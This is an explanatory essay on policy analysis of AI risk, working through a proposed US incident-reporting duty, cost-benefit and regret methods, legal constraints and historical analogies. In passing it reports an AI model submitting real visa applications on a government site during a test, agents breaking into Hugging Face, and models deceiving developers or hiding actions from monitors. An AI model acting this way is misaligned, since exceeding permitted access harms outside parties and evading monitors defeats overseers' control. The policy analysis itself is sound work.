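# Policy analysis in AI risk research: what it does, its methods, and how it connects technical findings to decisions

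## What policy analysis of AI risk involves

Policy analysis of AI risk studies what governments, companies and international bodies could do about dangers from advanced AI, and how well each action would work. The dangers include AI systems that help people build biological weapons or attack computer networks, and systems that escape their developers' control. An analyst starts with a decision maker who has some power to act, sets out the available options, and compares them against stated criteria, using evidence about their likely effects. Much of the work concerns frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models at a given time.

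Policy analysis comes from the general study of public policy and was in use decades before it was applied to AI. Dunn's standard textbook, *Public Policy Analysis*, treats it as an applied social science that addresses the practical problems of public and nonprofit organisations. Bardach's handbook, *A Practical Guide for Policy Analysis* (2012), calls it "more art than science" and assumes that analysts work under time pressure, for a client, and before an audience that includes opponents.

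Policy analysis is separate from technical safety research, which is the scientific and engineering work of making AI systems safe and measuring their dangerous abilities. A technical researcher might show that a model can break into a company's servers without human help. Policy analysts would then ask who should be told, whether the developer may still release the model, and what a government could do if the developer releases it anyway. They study AI governance, meaning the laws, standards, institutions and company policies that shape how people build and use AI.

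Policy analysis also borders on strategy research and advocacy. *The longtermist AI governance landscape*, an overview of work motivated by the very long-term effects of AI, orders the field from foundational to applied work. Strategy research sets high-level goals, for instance by asking how soon AI might transform society. Tactics research looks for plans to achieve them. Policy development turns a plan into a precise request in language that an official could adopt. Advocates then press for the policy, and civil servants or company staff carry it out. Policy analysis falls in the middle of this sequence and overlaps with the work on either side. Bardach accepts that analysts may bring an advocacy group's values to their jobs, but he considers a transparent method the mark of good work. An analyst who favours a rule still has to report any evidence that it would fail.

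### The steps, with one question carried through them

*A practical guide for policy analysis* (Bardach and Patashnik, 2024, seventh edition) divides the work into the eight steps of Bardach's "eightfold path": define the problem, assemble evidence, construct the alternatives, select the criteria, project the outcomes, confront the trade-offs, decide, and tell the story. Analysts rarely go through the steps just once, in order, because evidence gathered late often changes how they define the problem.

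Suppose a member of the US Congress asks an analyst whether federal law should require AI developers to report serious incidents to the government. The laws and incidents relevant to this hypothetical request are real.

Bardach warns against building a solution into the definition of a problem, as the member's question does. In his example, defining homelessness as "too little shelter" steers the analyst towards building shelters, while "too many families are homeless" leaves room for preventing the loss of a home. "Developers have no federal duty to report" has the same fault. A better version is "officials learn of too few serious AI failures, and too late." The analyst might then compare a reporting duty with inspections, protection for whistleblowers or public money for outside testing.

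Bardach also wants the definition to include a number where one exists. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an episode that provides one. Anthropic, a developer of frontier models, was testing a model on a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August 2026, and Anthropic disclosed the episode in October, about five months after the first filing. Nobody outside the companies knows how many similar episodes there have been.

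The analyst must also explain why this is a public problem. Bardach's usual test is market failure, where private incentives don't reflect costs or benefits to others. Market failure is plausible here because a developer that discloses a failure bears the embarrassment and legal exposure, while much of the benefit of the lesson goes to rival developers and the public.

Bardach uses "evidence" to mean information that could change what important people believe about the problem or its remedies. Because gathering it takes time and money, he suggests judging its worth by the chance that it changes the decision, the chance that the new decision turns out better, and the size of the improvement. Multiplying the three gives a rough value. In a hypothetical case, if a survey of developers had a 30% chance of changing the member's choice, and the new choice had a 50% chance of producing an outcome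 worth $20 million more, the survey would be worth about $3 million (0.3 × 0.5 × $20 million). An analyst who would give the same advice whatever the survey found should not run it.

Some of the evidence on the reporting question comes from other industries. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points to US systems that collect reports on aircraft incidents, vehicle defects, vaccine reactions and computer security breaches. Foreign AI law offers fewer examples to follow. Of the 105 records on serious incident reporting in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), 27 are provisions that impose or recommend some duty, and the other 78 are confirmed absences of a rule.

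Bardach advises starting with a long list of alternatives, including whatever powerful people already propose, and cutting it to two or three. The long list here would include a House bill from June 2026 that would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). It would also include a draft bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress. According to a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the draft's duties include reporting major safety incidents to the Department of Commerce.

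The first list of options should always include letting present trends continue. Bardach doesn't call this "doing nothing", because conditions change whether or not the client acts. Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* notes that California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and that New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027. In October 2026 a White House task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and put an official in charge of designing the process, Hoefer reports, and three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents. A new federal duty has to improve on these existing measures.

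After trimming the list of options, the analyst might keep two alongside present trends. The first is a duty to report only incidents that cause harm, modelled on the European Union's AI Act. Under the Act, as described in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), a "serious incident" is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Reports are due within 2 days for disruption of infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days otherwise. The second option is a duty that also covers near misses, which are events that could have caused such harm but did not.

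*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* breaks a reporting duty into an addressee, a trigger, a timeframe and a consequence for failing to report. The two options differ in their trigger. The other three elements are what Bardach calls variants, details an analyst can settle once the client has chosen a basic approach.

The analyst next chooses criteria for judging outcomes. An analyst may strongly favor an outcome but reject the policy option meant to produce it because that option will probably fail. For incident reporting, the criteria might be the share of serious failures that officials hear of in time to act, the cost to developers and the receiving agency, the protection of users' private data, and the chance of passing Congress. Choosing criteria involves value judgments, and Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) conclude in *An Instrument to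 Evaluate Governance Proposals* that policy analysis cannot be value-neutral. They recommend publishing the criteria and weights so that a reader who cares more about civil rights than national security can see where the analysis would reach a different result.

Bardach considers projecting the outcomes the hardest step. One way to begin is to test each option against past incidents. In 2026, agents built by the frontier developer OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that, according to California officials, the breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. The text of SB 53, which Sidhu and colleagues quote, helps explain why. Of its four kinds of "critical safety incident", two require death or bodily injury, and a third requires harm from a catastrophic risk that has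 come to pass. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A federal law with the same threshold would probably not have required a report of the breach either.

A reporting duty triggered by security breaches would work better. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) describes one in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which requires signatories to report a cybersecurity breach within 5 days. GovAI notes that OpenAI did notify the EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident. The visa applications are a harder case, because the department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. A duty to report only actual harm would probably not cover them, and a duty to report near misses would cover them only if the law defined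 "near miss" broadly.

Two incidents are a weak test, and both became public. A reporting duty also covers only incidents that somebody notices. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents. Even a broad legal trigger would miss failures that neither monitors nor users recognise.

No option is best on every criterion. The near-miss duty gives earlier warning, but it burdens the companies that write the reports and the officials who read them, and neither the California law nor the European one has yet produced a count that analysts could use to estimate how many reports to expect. Short deadlines give officials early notice of events, but before the developer understands them. The European Commission's draft template eases that conflict by splitting the report, so that the developer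 describes what went wrong and the likely cause in a first notice and can leave the root cause for the final version. Bardach advises stating trade-offs in amounts where possible, which here means asking how many extra reports an agency would have to read for each extra warning it could use.

The recommendation then depends on what the client values. For a member who puts early warning first and would pay for a competent office to read the reports, the analysis above favours a federal reporting duty that covers listed kinds of near miss, including security breaches. It would require a short first notice and a fuller report later, and would have a fixed date for review. A member more worried about the burden on developers could reasonably choose the harm-only duty, or wait a year to see what the state laws produce. Telling the story means setting out the problem, a few options, the projected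 outcomes with their evidence, and the trade-offs in a form that a busy person can follow. Bardach leaves a recommendation optional, since some clients want only the comparison.

### Forms of work, analysts and products

A single memo of this kind draws on several types of research. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research*, a career guide from a nonprofit that advises people on high-impact work, lists four types. Policy development identifies which specific policies would reduce the largest risks and how much each would set back other goals. For incident reporting, that means specifying which incidents must be reported and by when. Strategy and feasibility research examines what is politically and technically achievable, which coalition could pass it and who would enforce it. Even a well-drafted requirement is of little use to a client who cannot get enough votes to pass it, and Congress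 had not passed any federal AI law by mid-October 2026.

The third form is technical research that informs policy. 80,000 Hours lists the governance of computing power, security standards for frontier AI and methods for testing dangerous capabilities as examples. In the reporting case, a technical researcher could work out which logs a developer must keep for an investigator to reconstruct what an AI agent did. The fourth form, forecasting and measurement, tracks the growth of AI capabilities, computing power and use, so that a rule written this year still fits the systems in use when it takes effect.

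*Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law and AI, sorts the same field by purpose, into work that clarifies the problem, work that identifies options and work that recommends policies. It found more organised literature on the nature of the problem than on drafting concrete proposals, which leaves people writing statutes with less to draw on.

Think tanks do much of this work. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington and the RAND Corporation study AI and security, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience advises the British government on extreme risks. Research nonprofits include GovAI, the Institute for Law and AI, and Epoch AI, which measures trends in AI development. Inside the US government, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests frontier models for national security risks. These names come from 80,000 Hours' own selection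 of organisations, which, as it discloses, includes its main funder.

AI companies also employ governance researchers, who know the systems better than outsiders do but whose employer will be subject to the rules. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the company's draft would let the government block a model only if the danger is foreseeable and imminent and could cause more than $1 billion in losses or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than a competing House bill, the FRONTIER Act. Carvão and colleagues cite the economist George Stigler's argument that firms with a concentrated stake in a rule have stronger reasons to shape it than the dispersed public has. That is a reason to check a company's draft clause by clause. The Baker Botts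 summary notes, for example, that Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on incident reporting.

Analysts choose a format to suit the reader. Long reports serve officials and other researchers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) examines how California should implement SB 53, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. Memos go to one client and often stay private, so the published literature shows only part of the field's work; *Advanced AI Governance* estimates that it captured at best about 70% of the work on many of its questions. Experts also testify, as CSET researchers did when they told Congress how useful export controls on AI hardware might be. Organisations respond to public consultations, and several commented on the draft of the EU's AI Act. Draft legal text, such as Anthropic's bill, is the product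 closest to a decision. It is uncertain how often this work changes decisions, and several experts told 80,000 Hours that much of the research may prove useless.

### Three difficulties that shape the methods

AI changes faster than law does, which is known as the "pacing problem". Carvão and colleagues connect this problem with the Collingridge dilemma. In a 1980 book, David Collingridge argued that a society can steer a technology easily while it is young, but does not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Writers on AI discuss a closely related choice, called the evidence dilemma, between acting early on weak evidence and waiting while harm may occur.

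Collingridge proposed ways of living with the dilemma, such as keeping several technical options open, preferring systems that tolerate error, and favouring decisions that people can easily correct once they turn out wrong. Genus and Stirling complain that many authors cite the dilemma but few engage with the rest of his work. A reporting duty fits his advice well because it leaves the technology alone, a legislature can amend it, and it supplies the information that early regulators lack. New York's legislature has already made one such correction. An earlier version of the RAISE Act tied safety incidents to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or to $1 billion in damage, and the final version adopted California's definition before the law came into force. Yet the Hugging Face breach, which happened within a year of California adopting that definition, fell outside it.

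Companies also hold most of the information. They run the models, keep the logs and decide which test results to publish. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* presents incident reporting partly as a way to narrow this information gap between government and industry. Until then, outsiders work with a sample that the companies partly select. GovAI observes that the public learned of the recent incidents only through independent research and through disclosures by AI firms, their victims and government evaluators. A company that discloses a lot may therefore look more dangerous than one that stays silent. Sidhu and colleagues add that even developers have only some of the information, because signs of an incident can be scattered among cloud providers, business customers and the makers of other applications.

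Finally, the gravest harms have no precedent. Baker Botts found no case of damage above $1 billion or of widespread deaths in the incident reports that leading developers had recently disclosed. Analysts therefore can't calculate a rate of AI catastrophe the way aviation analysts calculate crashes per million flights. They must reason from related events, expert opinion or experiments on single links in the causal chain. This makes near misses more important as evidence. According to Sidhu and colleagues, mature high-risk industries formally track near misses to detect danger, but AI has no widely adopted equivalent. Even with such a record, analysts would have no data on dangers whose early stages have yet to appear.

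Because of these gaps, analysts combine several kinds of evidence, each suited to a different question.

| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer | Example from incident reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Appraisal of options | Which action does best on the stated criteria, and at what cost? | Is a near-miss duty worth the extra reports? |
| Historical comparison | How did similar rules work for other technologies? | Did reporting make air travel safer? |
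| Expert judgement | How likely is an event with no track record? | What are the odds of an AI incident that kills 50 people within five years? |
| Experiments | What can an AI system, or a person using one, do under controlled conditions? | Can a model hide its actions from its developer's monitors? |
| Observation of companies and laws | What do developers and officials do once a rule applies? | Which incidents reach the authorities, and how late? |
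| Counts of laws and papers | Which problems have rules or research, and which have none? | How many jurisdictions have a reporting duty? |

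## Comparing policy options by cost, law and uncertainty

Analysts usually have to compare options before anyone has tried them. Economists do this with cost-benefit analysis, which converts the good and bad effects of a rule into money and adds them up. If a rule is meant to make an accident less likely, the test is to adopt it when

(fall in probability × loss avoided) + other benefits > cost.

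The fall in probability is the yearly chance of the accident without the rule minus the chance with it. A rule that cut the yearly chance of a $1 trillion accident from 1% to 0.9% would save 0.1% of $1 trillion, or $1 billion a year on average. The rule would be worth adopting if it cost less than that per year.

With AI rules, the fall in probability is usually the number that nobody has. Analysts can set the other benefits aside and solve for it, which gives the break-even form:

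required fall in probability = cost / loss.

A hypothetical law requires independent auditors to inspect every frontier developer once a year. It costs developers and the government a combined $500 million a year, and the accident it is meant to help prevent would cost $1 trillion. The annual cost is 0.05% of the cost of the accident, so the law breaks even if it lowers the yearly chance of the accident by 0.05 percentage points, for instance from 1% to 0.95%. An official may be able to judge whether audits would lower the risk by at least that much, even if they can't estimate the exact reduction.

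How hard this figure is to reach depends on the initial risk. If the yearly chance of the accident is 1%, audits have to remove a twentieth of it. At 0.1%, they have to remove half. At 0.02%, even audits that removed all of the risk would lose money, because the whole risk is smaller than the required reduction.

### Unknown effects, extreme losses and delay

An analyst who knows how well audits must work to break even still needs evidence that they work that well, for instance from trials in which auditors look for planted faults. Audits might even raise the risk if a clean report makes a company careless. Analysts also can't simply add up the effects of several rules, since an audit law and a reporting law may catch the same failures.

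Very large losses cause a different problem. US agencies value the prevention of one death at roughly $10 million. They base this "value of a statistical life" on what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, the group would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. At that value, an accident that killed all 340 million Americans would cost $3.4 quadrillion, and the audit law would break even by lowering the yearly risk of such an accident by about one in seven million. Almost any rule would pass this test, including a badly designed one, so the test doesn't help analysts choose between rules.

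Delay, by contrast, makes the law harder to justify. If waiting for auditors holds back useful products and costs the public $5 billion a year, the full cost of the law is $5.5 billion, and the fall in risk needed to justify it rises from 0.05 to 0.55 percentage points.

Delaying AI can also lead to deaths if AI would speed up medicine. In a set of slides, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) considers an AI that brings growth of 10% a year together with a one-time chance of killing everyone. People who gain the same satisfaction from every doubling of their income (economists call this log utility) would accept a 33% chance of extinction. If extra income loses its value faster than that, the acceptable risk drops to 2% or less, since people who already live well mostly want more years of life. But if AI also halved death rates, these same people would accept a risk of about 25%.

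The answer therefore ranges from 2% to 33% depending on assumptions about people's preferences and medicine that no test of an AI system could settle. A summary for non-economists of Jones's earlier work, *The AI Dilemma*, describes the extreme case, in which AI is certain to bring infinite growth. If the satisfaction people get from consumption has no limit, any risk short of certain extinction is then worth taking. This result is a good reason to distrust the formula when the stakes are this large.

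### How much to spend on preventing catastrophe

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) takes the development of AI as given and calculates how much to spend on making it safer. It starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP to limit a disease with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of GDP per head (about $85,000). According to Gilson (2026), Jones is concerned that somebody might use AI to make a weapon such as an engineered virus, or that a superintelligent AI might wipe people out, perhaps without malice.

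In the model, a typical person divides income between consumption and safety for one period, at the end of which the catastrophe either happens or doesn't. The best share of income to spend on safety, *s*, satisfies

*s* / (1 − *s*) = responsiveness of the risk to spending × size of the risk × value of remaining life.

Jones starts with deliberately low numbers. He assumes that 1% more spending lowers the risk by 0.01% of its level (a responsiveness of 0.01), that the risk is 1%, and that the rest of an average American's life is worth 180 years of consumption. Multiplying these three numbers gives 0.018, which would justify spending about 1.8% of GDP.

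The full model's baseline assumes a 1% risk that arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The baseline gives no weight to future generations. The best choice is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Giving weight to one future generation as large as the present population raises the best level of spending to 29.5% of GDP.

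Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn from wide ranges, including a risk anywhere between 0% and 2%. The best amount of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, where the risk was small or money did little to reduce it. The best amount in the baseline also falls to zero if safety spending is five times less effective, or if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%.

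This makes effectiveness the weak point of the estimate. Jones draws it uniformly from 0 to 99%, a range that reflects ignorance rather than measurement. The result supports a large budget only for someone who already believes that safety work can reduce the risk a fair amount, and an analyst can't use it to choose between audits, research and secure data centres.

Other economists have questioned whether Covid is the right comparison. Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, points out that Covid caused identifiable deaths and that the costs of fighting it were well defined, while both the AI catastrophe and its remedy are vaguer. He suggests climate change as another parallel, since its trends are more predictable and the US spends roughly 0.6 to 1.2% of GDP on preventing it. He also doubts the surveys of AI researchers behind the risk figures,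 because answers change with how the questions are framed.

Lashkari's most damaging objection for policy is that safety spending may not be separable from AI development. Most measures that researchers propose would also affect how fast companies build AI, and the spending model leaves out the benefits this would delay. He put AI investment at about 1% of US GDP at the time, so spending 15.8% on safety alone is hard to imagine.

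Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, accepts that society should invest significantly more in reducing this risk but doubts that governments will. She compares it with asteroids, which can also threaten everyone at once. She estimates that the US spent about $3 billion to lower the chance of losing its population to an asteroid by 0.0012 percentage points over ten years. For a population of 340 million, that is about $0.75 million per expected life saved, a tenth of the $7.5 million benchmark she takes from Jones. Yet 60% of Americans in a 2023 survey thought asteroid defence should be NASA's highest priority.

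One reason Chevalier gives for low spending on asteroids is that a country that pays for protection also protects everyone else, which tempts other countries to pay nothing. The problem is worse with AI, because if the US accepted costly limits on development, its rivals might take more risks to gain ground. An analyst who recommends spending on the scale of Jones's number should therefore also explain how to bring in other countries. Low spending on asteroids doesn't prove that Jones's number is wrong, and Chevalier doesn't claim it does.

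### Choosing when nobody agrees on the odds

These calculations all need a probability, but under deep uncertainty analysts can't agree on how likely the outcomes are or on a model of how they arise. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed robust decision making for such cases. An analyst runs each option through many possible futures on a computer, finds the conditions in which it does badly, and revises it to cope with them. The aim is a policy that does tolerably well in all the futures, even if some other option would do better in each one.

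One way to compare the results is by regret, which is how much worse an option turns out than the best option for the same future. The table applies this to three hypothetical options, using invented numbers. Each cell gives the total yearly cost in billions of dollars, including the expected loss from accidents and the benefits lost through delay, with the regret in brackets. Without a new rule, the yearly chance of the $1 trillion accident is zero in the "little danger" future, 1% in the middle one and 3% in the last.

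| Option | Little danger | Danger that audits catch | Danger that audits mostly miss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new rule | 0 (0) | 10 (7) | 30 (20) | 20 |
| Yearly audits | 0.5 (0.5) | 3 (0) | 20 (10) | 10 |
| Licence required before release | 6 (6) | 7 (4) | 10 (0) | 6 |

An analyst who wants to minimize the largest regret would choose the licence, whose largest regret is $6 billion. That choice depends on the cost of delay. If licensing cost $6 billion more in every future, its largest regret would rise to $12 billion. The largest regret for audits would fall to $4 billion, because the licence would have a smaller advantage in the worst future, and the analyst would choose audits instead.

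Lashkari suggests that people who dislike unknown odds could instead choose the action that does best under the least favourable probabilities anyone considers plausible. If nobody can rule out the worst future, this means comparing worst-case costs. The licence is then still the better choice after its price rises, because it would cost $16 billion in the worst case, compared with $20 billion for audits. Two reasonable rules for being careful can therefore lead to opposite choices from the same numbers, so the client should know which one the analyst used.

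A staged option could do better than the three fixed options in the table. Congress could require audits now and give an agency the power to demand licences if auditors or incident reports reveal serious danger. Suppose this costs 1, 4 and 14 in the three futures, since the agency would react late in the last one. With the table's original costs, its largest regret is then 4, lower than for any of the fixed options. Lashkari similarly points out that Jones's model fixes the spending decision at the start, although people will learn more about the danger as they use the technology.

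Robust decision making doesn't require people to agree on how likely each future is, but someone still has to decide which futures to include. If human extinction were priced by the value of a statistical life, its cost would be thousands of times larger than that of any other future, so the decision to include it or leave it out would determine which policy is chosen.

### Whether the law allows it

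Lawyers also have to check each option, because a court can strike down an economically sound rule. They first ask who has the authority to make the rule. Congress can regulate frontier developers through its power over interstate commerce. A federal agency can require audits only if a statute gives it that power, and since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. A president also needs a statute to issue an order that binds private companies. President Biden's 2023 order on AI used the Defense Production Act to make developers report on their models.

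A higher law may then override the rule. Under the US Constitution, valid federal law prevails over conflicting state law, so Congress could override a state audit requirement. Anthropic's draft bill, for example, would displace some state duties to report incidents. The Constitution also limits Congress. A law that made developers publish their auditors' opinions could face a challenge under the First Amendment, which restricts the government's power to compel speech. Giving the reports to an agency in confidence would lower that risk, but the public would learn less.

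Enforcing the audit law would require auditors who understand frontier models, a right to see company records, and penalties large enough to matter to companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars. It would also require leverage over foreign developers, such as control of their access to American customers. Several policy experts whom Carvão and colleagues interviewed warned that a law's effect depends on years of funding and enforcement as well as on its text.

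Analysts can include some of this legal doubt in the break-even calculation. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a court cancels the audit law after developers have paid for it. The law then has only a 70% chance of delivering its benefit, so the fall in risk needed to break even, if the law survives, rises from 0.05 to about 0.07 percentage points. But no estimate of benefits can offset a fatal legal defect.

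### Language models as tools for the analyst

In 2026 three research teams tried using language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, for parts of this work. The models sorted legal texts, searched through combinations of measures and represented members of the public. None of the teams estimated how much a rule would lower the chance of a catastrophe, so that number, the hardest to estimate in the cost-benefit test, remains as uncertain as before.

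Carvão and colleagues built a tool that scores a proposal on five attributes: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. Each attribute has a weighted checklist, with 31 items in all. Software splits a bill into 200-word passages, turns each passage and each checklist item into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures how close each passage is to each item. The team interviewed 24 experts for about 30 minutes each to check the attributes and checklists. The experts found the weights too abstract to criticise as numbers, so the weights rest largely on the team's own judgement.

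The team then gave six commercial models the same checklists and asked for scores from 0 to 100. Some put nearly all the weight on a bill's main theme. For the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large online platforms, the team's tool gave 50 for antitrust and 39 for industrial policy. Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave 100 and 2.5, and xAI's Grok 4.1 Thinking gave 100 and 0. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 spread their scores more widely. An analyst who relied on one model could therefore miss a bill's secondary provisions, or get different scores by switching models.

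It is less clear which scores are right. The Digital Markets Act is mainly about competition, so a tool that rates it 50 on antitrust and 39 on industrial policy may be understating a real difference. Carvão and colleagues concede that their method tends to push scores towards the middle, and they don't claim their tool is superior. They also used only one style of prompt. A more serious limit for legal work is that the tool detects whether a bill discusses a subject but doesn't distinguish a clause that imposes a duty from one that grants an exemption. It can help a congressional aide find the relevant parts of 200 bills, but someone still has to read those parts to see what they do.

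Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, searched for good combinations of policy proposals. They studied three harms from AI in the media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. Members of the public had suggested actions against each, such as making news publishers disclose their use of AI. The 31 actions against political manipulation alone can be combined in more than 2 billion ways.

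To test a combination of actions, the team had a language model rewrite short stories about the harm as if those actions were in force. A model that the team had tuned to match human ratings then judged how severe and widespread the harm was in the original and rewritten stories. The score was the reduction in harm plus the public's support for the actions, minus their cost. The team searched for high-scoring combinations with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mixes and slightly alters the best ones found so far.

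The actions chosen depended largely on the weights. With equal weight on harm, cost and public support, the search usually chose one or two popular and fairly cheap actions. When only harm counted, it chose 11 on average. Yet the single action typical of the equal-weight runs lowered severity by 1.28 points on a five-point scale, compared with 1.76 for the much longer lists. This may be because a model asked to rewrite a story with a policy in force tends to write a happier story whatever the policy is. Barnett and colleagues stress that the study measured perceived harm. Comparing the policies with deliberately useless ones would help show how much of the improvement is real.

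The human ratings were also unreliable. People who rated the same story in the original data barely agreed with each other (0.07 on a scale where 1 is full agreement), although the model's ratings followed the average human rating fairly well in a later sample. The four researchers served as the expert panel on cost, and any one of them could veto an action as legally or technically impossible. When the search ignored cost, and therefore the vetoes, 67% of the runs included at least one vetoed action. Legal screening matters, but a veto can also exclude too much. The panel ruled out having social media companies label AI-generated posts because nobody can reliably detect them all, yet China has required platforms to label such content since 2025. The method has not yet been tried with policymakers or on a catastrophic risk.

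*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) also studied public preferences. A "pluralistic agent" is an AI agent that interviews a person and then argues for that person's views in a discussion with other agents. In the study, 746 Americans divided a budget among four priorities on an AI safety topic. Each did this in three ways, in random order: by joining a discussion with AI agents, by sending an agent to represent them, and by giving their views to a single AI that wrote the policy.

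People were most satisfied when they took part themselves, with an average rating of 7.6 out of 10, compared with 6.9 for sending an agent and 6.1 for the single AI. Anthis and colleagues report that agents recovered 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct participation. That figure matches the results of a longer questionnaire, while the ten-point ratings give just over half. Agents did about as well as direct participation on the fairness of the process. People who took part directly also changed their budgets slightly more, by an average of 15.4 percentage points compared with 13.9, which is relevant because deliberation is partly meant to give people reasons to change their minds.

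In 5,947 further discussions among agents that represented simulated people, an agent had more influence when it was instructed to write at length, cooperate less or state its demands in numbers. Agents that spoke later also had more influence. Influence varied by model too, and Claude Opus 5 had the most of the five. A lobby could use these tactics to skew a public consultation, and 80% of the human participants said they were moderately or extremely worried about such manipulation.

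The study also had no discussion among people only, which is the comparison an official would most want, because all the other speakers were AIs playing roles. When the team let simulated people draft policies in ordinary language, the simulated people were so easily satisfied that every discussion ended at the earliest possible round. The team switched to fixed budgets to force some disagreement.

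## Historical cases and the dispute over how much evidence to require

Analysts can study past technologies to see what happened when governments acted early, late or never, which gives them some evidence about rules that people have tried. They can't learn from these cases how much a rule would lower the risk, which is the number missing from the cost-benefit test.

To use this evidence, an analyst chooses cases, states the mechanism that the old case and the new one should share, and looks for disanalogies, which are differences that would stop the mechanism from working. A comparison between AI companies and tobacco companies, for example, needs a mechanism such as "a company that holds evidence of harm tends to hide it if releasing it would reduce sales." An analyst can check each part of that claim against AI developers. The difference between cigarettes and software doesn't matter here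 because it doesn't affect whether a company hides its research. A law that made developers publish their test results would be an important disanalogy because it would limit what they could hide.

The choice of historical cases can bias conclusions about how much evidence to require. Suppose that 50 technologies drew early warnings over a century, and that 10 did great harm while 40 turned out fairly safe. A study of three harmful ones would find in each case that officials should have acted sooner. It would miss the 40 for which strict early rules would have cost money and prevented little harm.

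### The histories in the California report

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill called SB 1047 and asked a group of academics how the state should govern frontier models. Their answer, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, relies heavily on historical comparison. The working group looked for critical junctures, when regulation could have changed the outcome, and read newspapers, journal articles and government documents from those moments. Such sources help an analyst judge what officials could have known when they decided.

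The early internet is the working group's example of path dependence, in which an early choice becomes very hard to reverse. The US Defense Department built the network for a small community whose members trusted one another. By 1976 researchers had documented 339 computer crimes with an average loss of $544,000, and had explained why operating systems were so hard to secure. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program to count the machines on the internet. It spread beyond his control and compromised 5–10% of them within a day. Morris became the first person convicted under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but the weaknesses he had exposed remained when the network became commercial. The group concludes that officials should build safety into AI early, and that otherwise courts will set the rules one case at a time.

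This history is good evidence that early design choices last, but weaker evidence that officials could have made better ones, because a more secure network might have grown more slowly or lost out to a rival. The group's damage figures are also hard to reconcile. It puts the cost of the missed opportunity at millions of dollars a year, but consumers' losses at 0.9–4.1% of GDP, which for the United States would be at least $250 billion. The group also notes that AI regulators have an advantage, because developers can test an AI system in isolation and have more control over its release.

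Strong studies linked smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s. Tobacco companies' own research agreed, but they kept it to themselves. In public they stressed uncertainty and funded organisations that called for more studies. "Doubt is our product," one executive wrote. The US Surgeon General confirmed the link in 1964, and two years later cigarette packs had to carry a one-line warning that smoking may be hazardous. The industry had lobbied for that line and against stronger warnings, including a skull and crossbones proposed in South Dakota. Weak federal regulation then overrode state efforts to do more. Much of the companies' evidence came out only through lawsuits, which led in 1998 to a settlement that cost them an estimated $200–240 billion over its first 25 years.

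Energy companies had a similar reason to keep quiet about a harm that lay decades ahead. In 1968 a report for the American Petroleum Institute linked rising carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas. Researchers at ExxonMobil later modelled global warming with 63–83% accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections speculative. Officials who waited for victims before acting would have acted far too late, and companies held some of the best models. The working group concludes that outside experts should check companies' risk assessments and that officials should accept simulations as evidence. It treats the Stern Review, a study for the British government, as the example to follow. The review estimated that unchecked climate change could cost 5% of GDP a year, and perhaps as much as 20%, while cutting emissions would cost about 1%.

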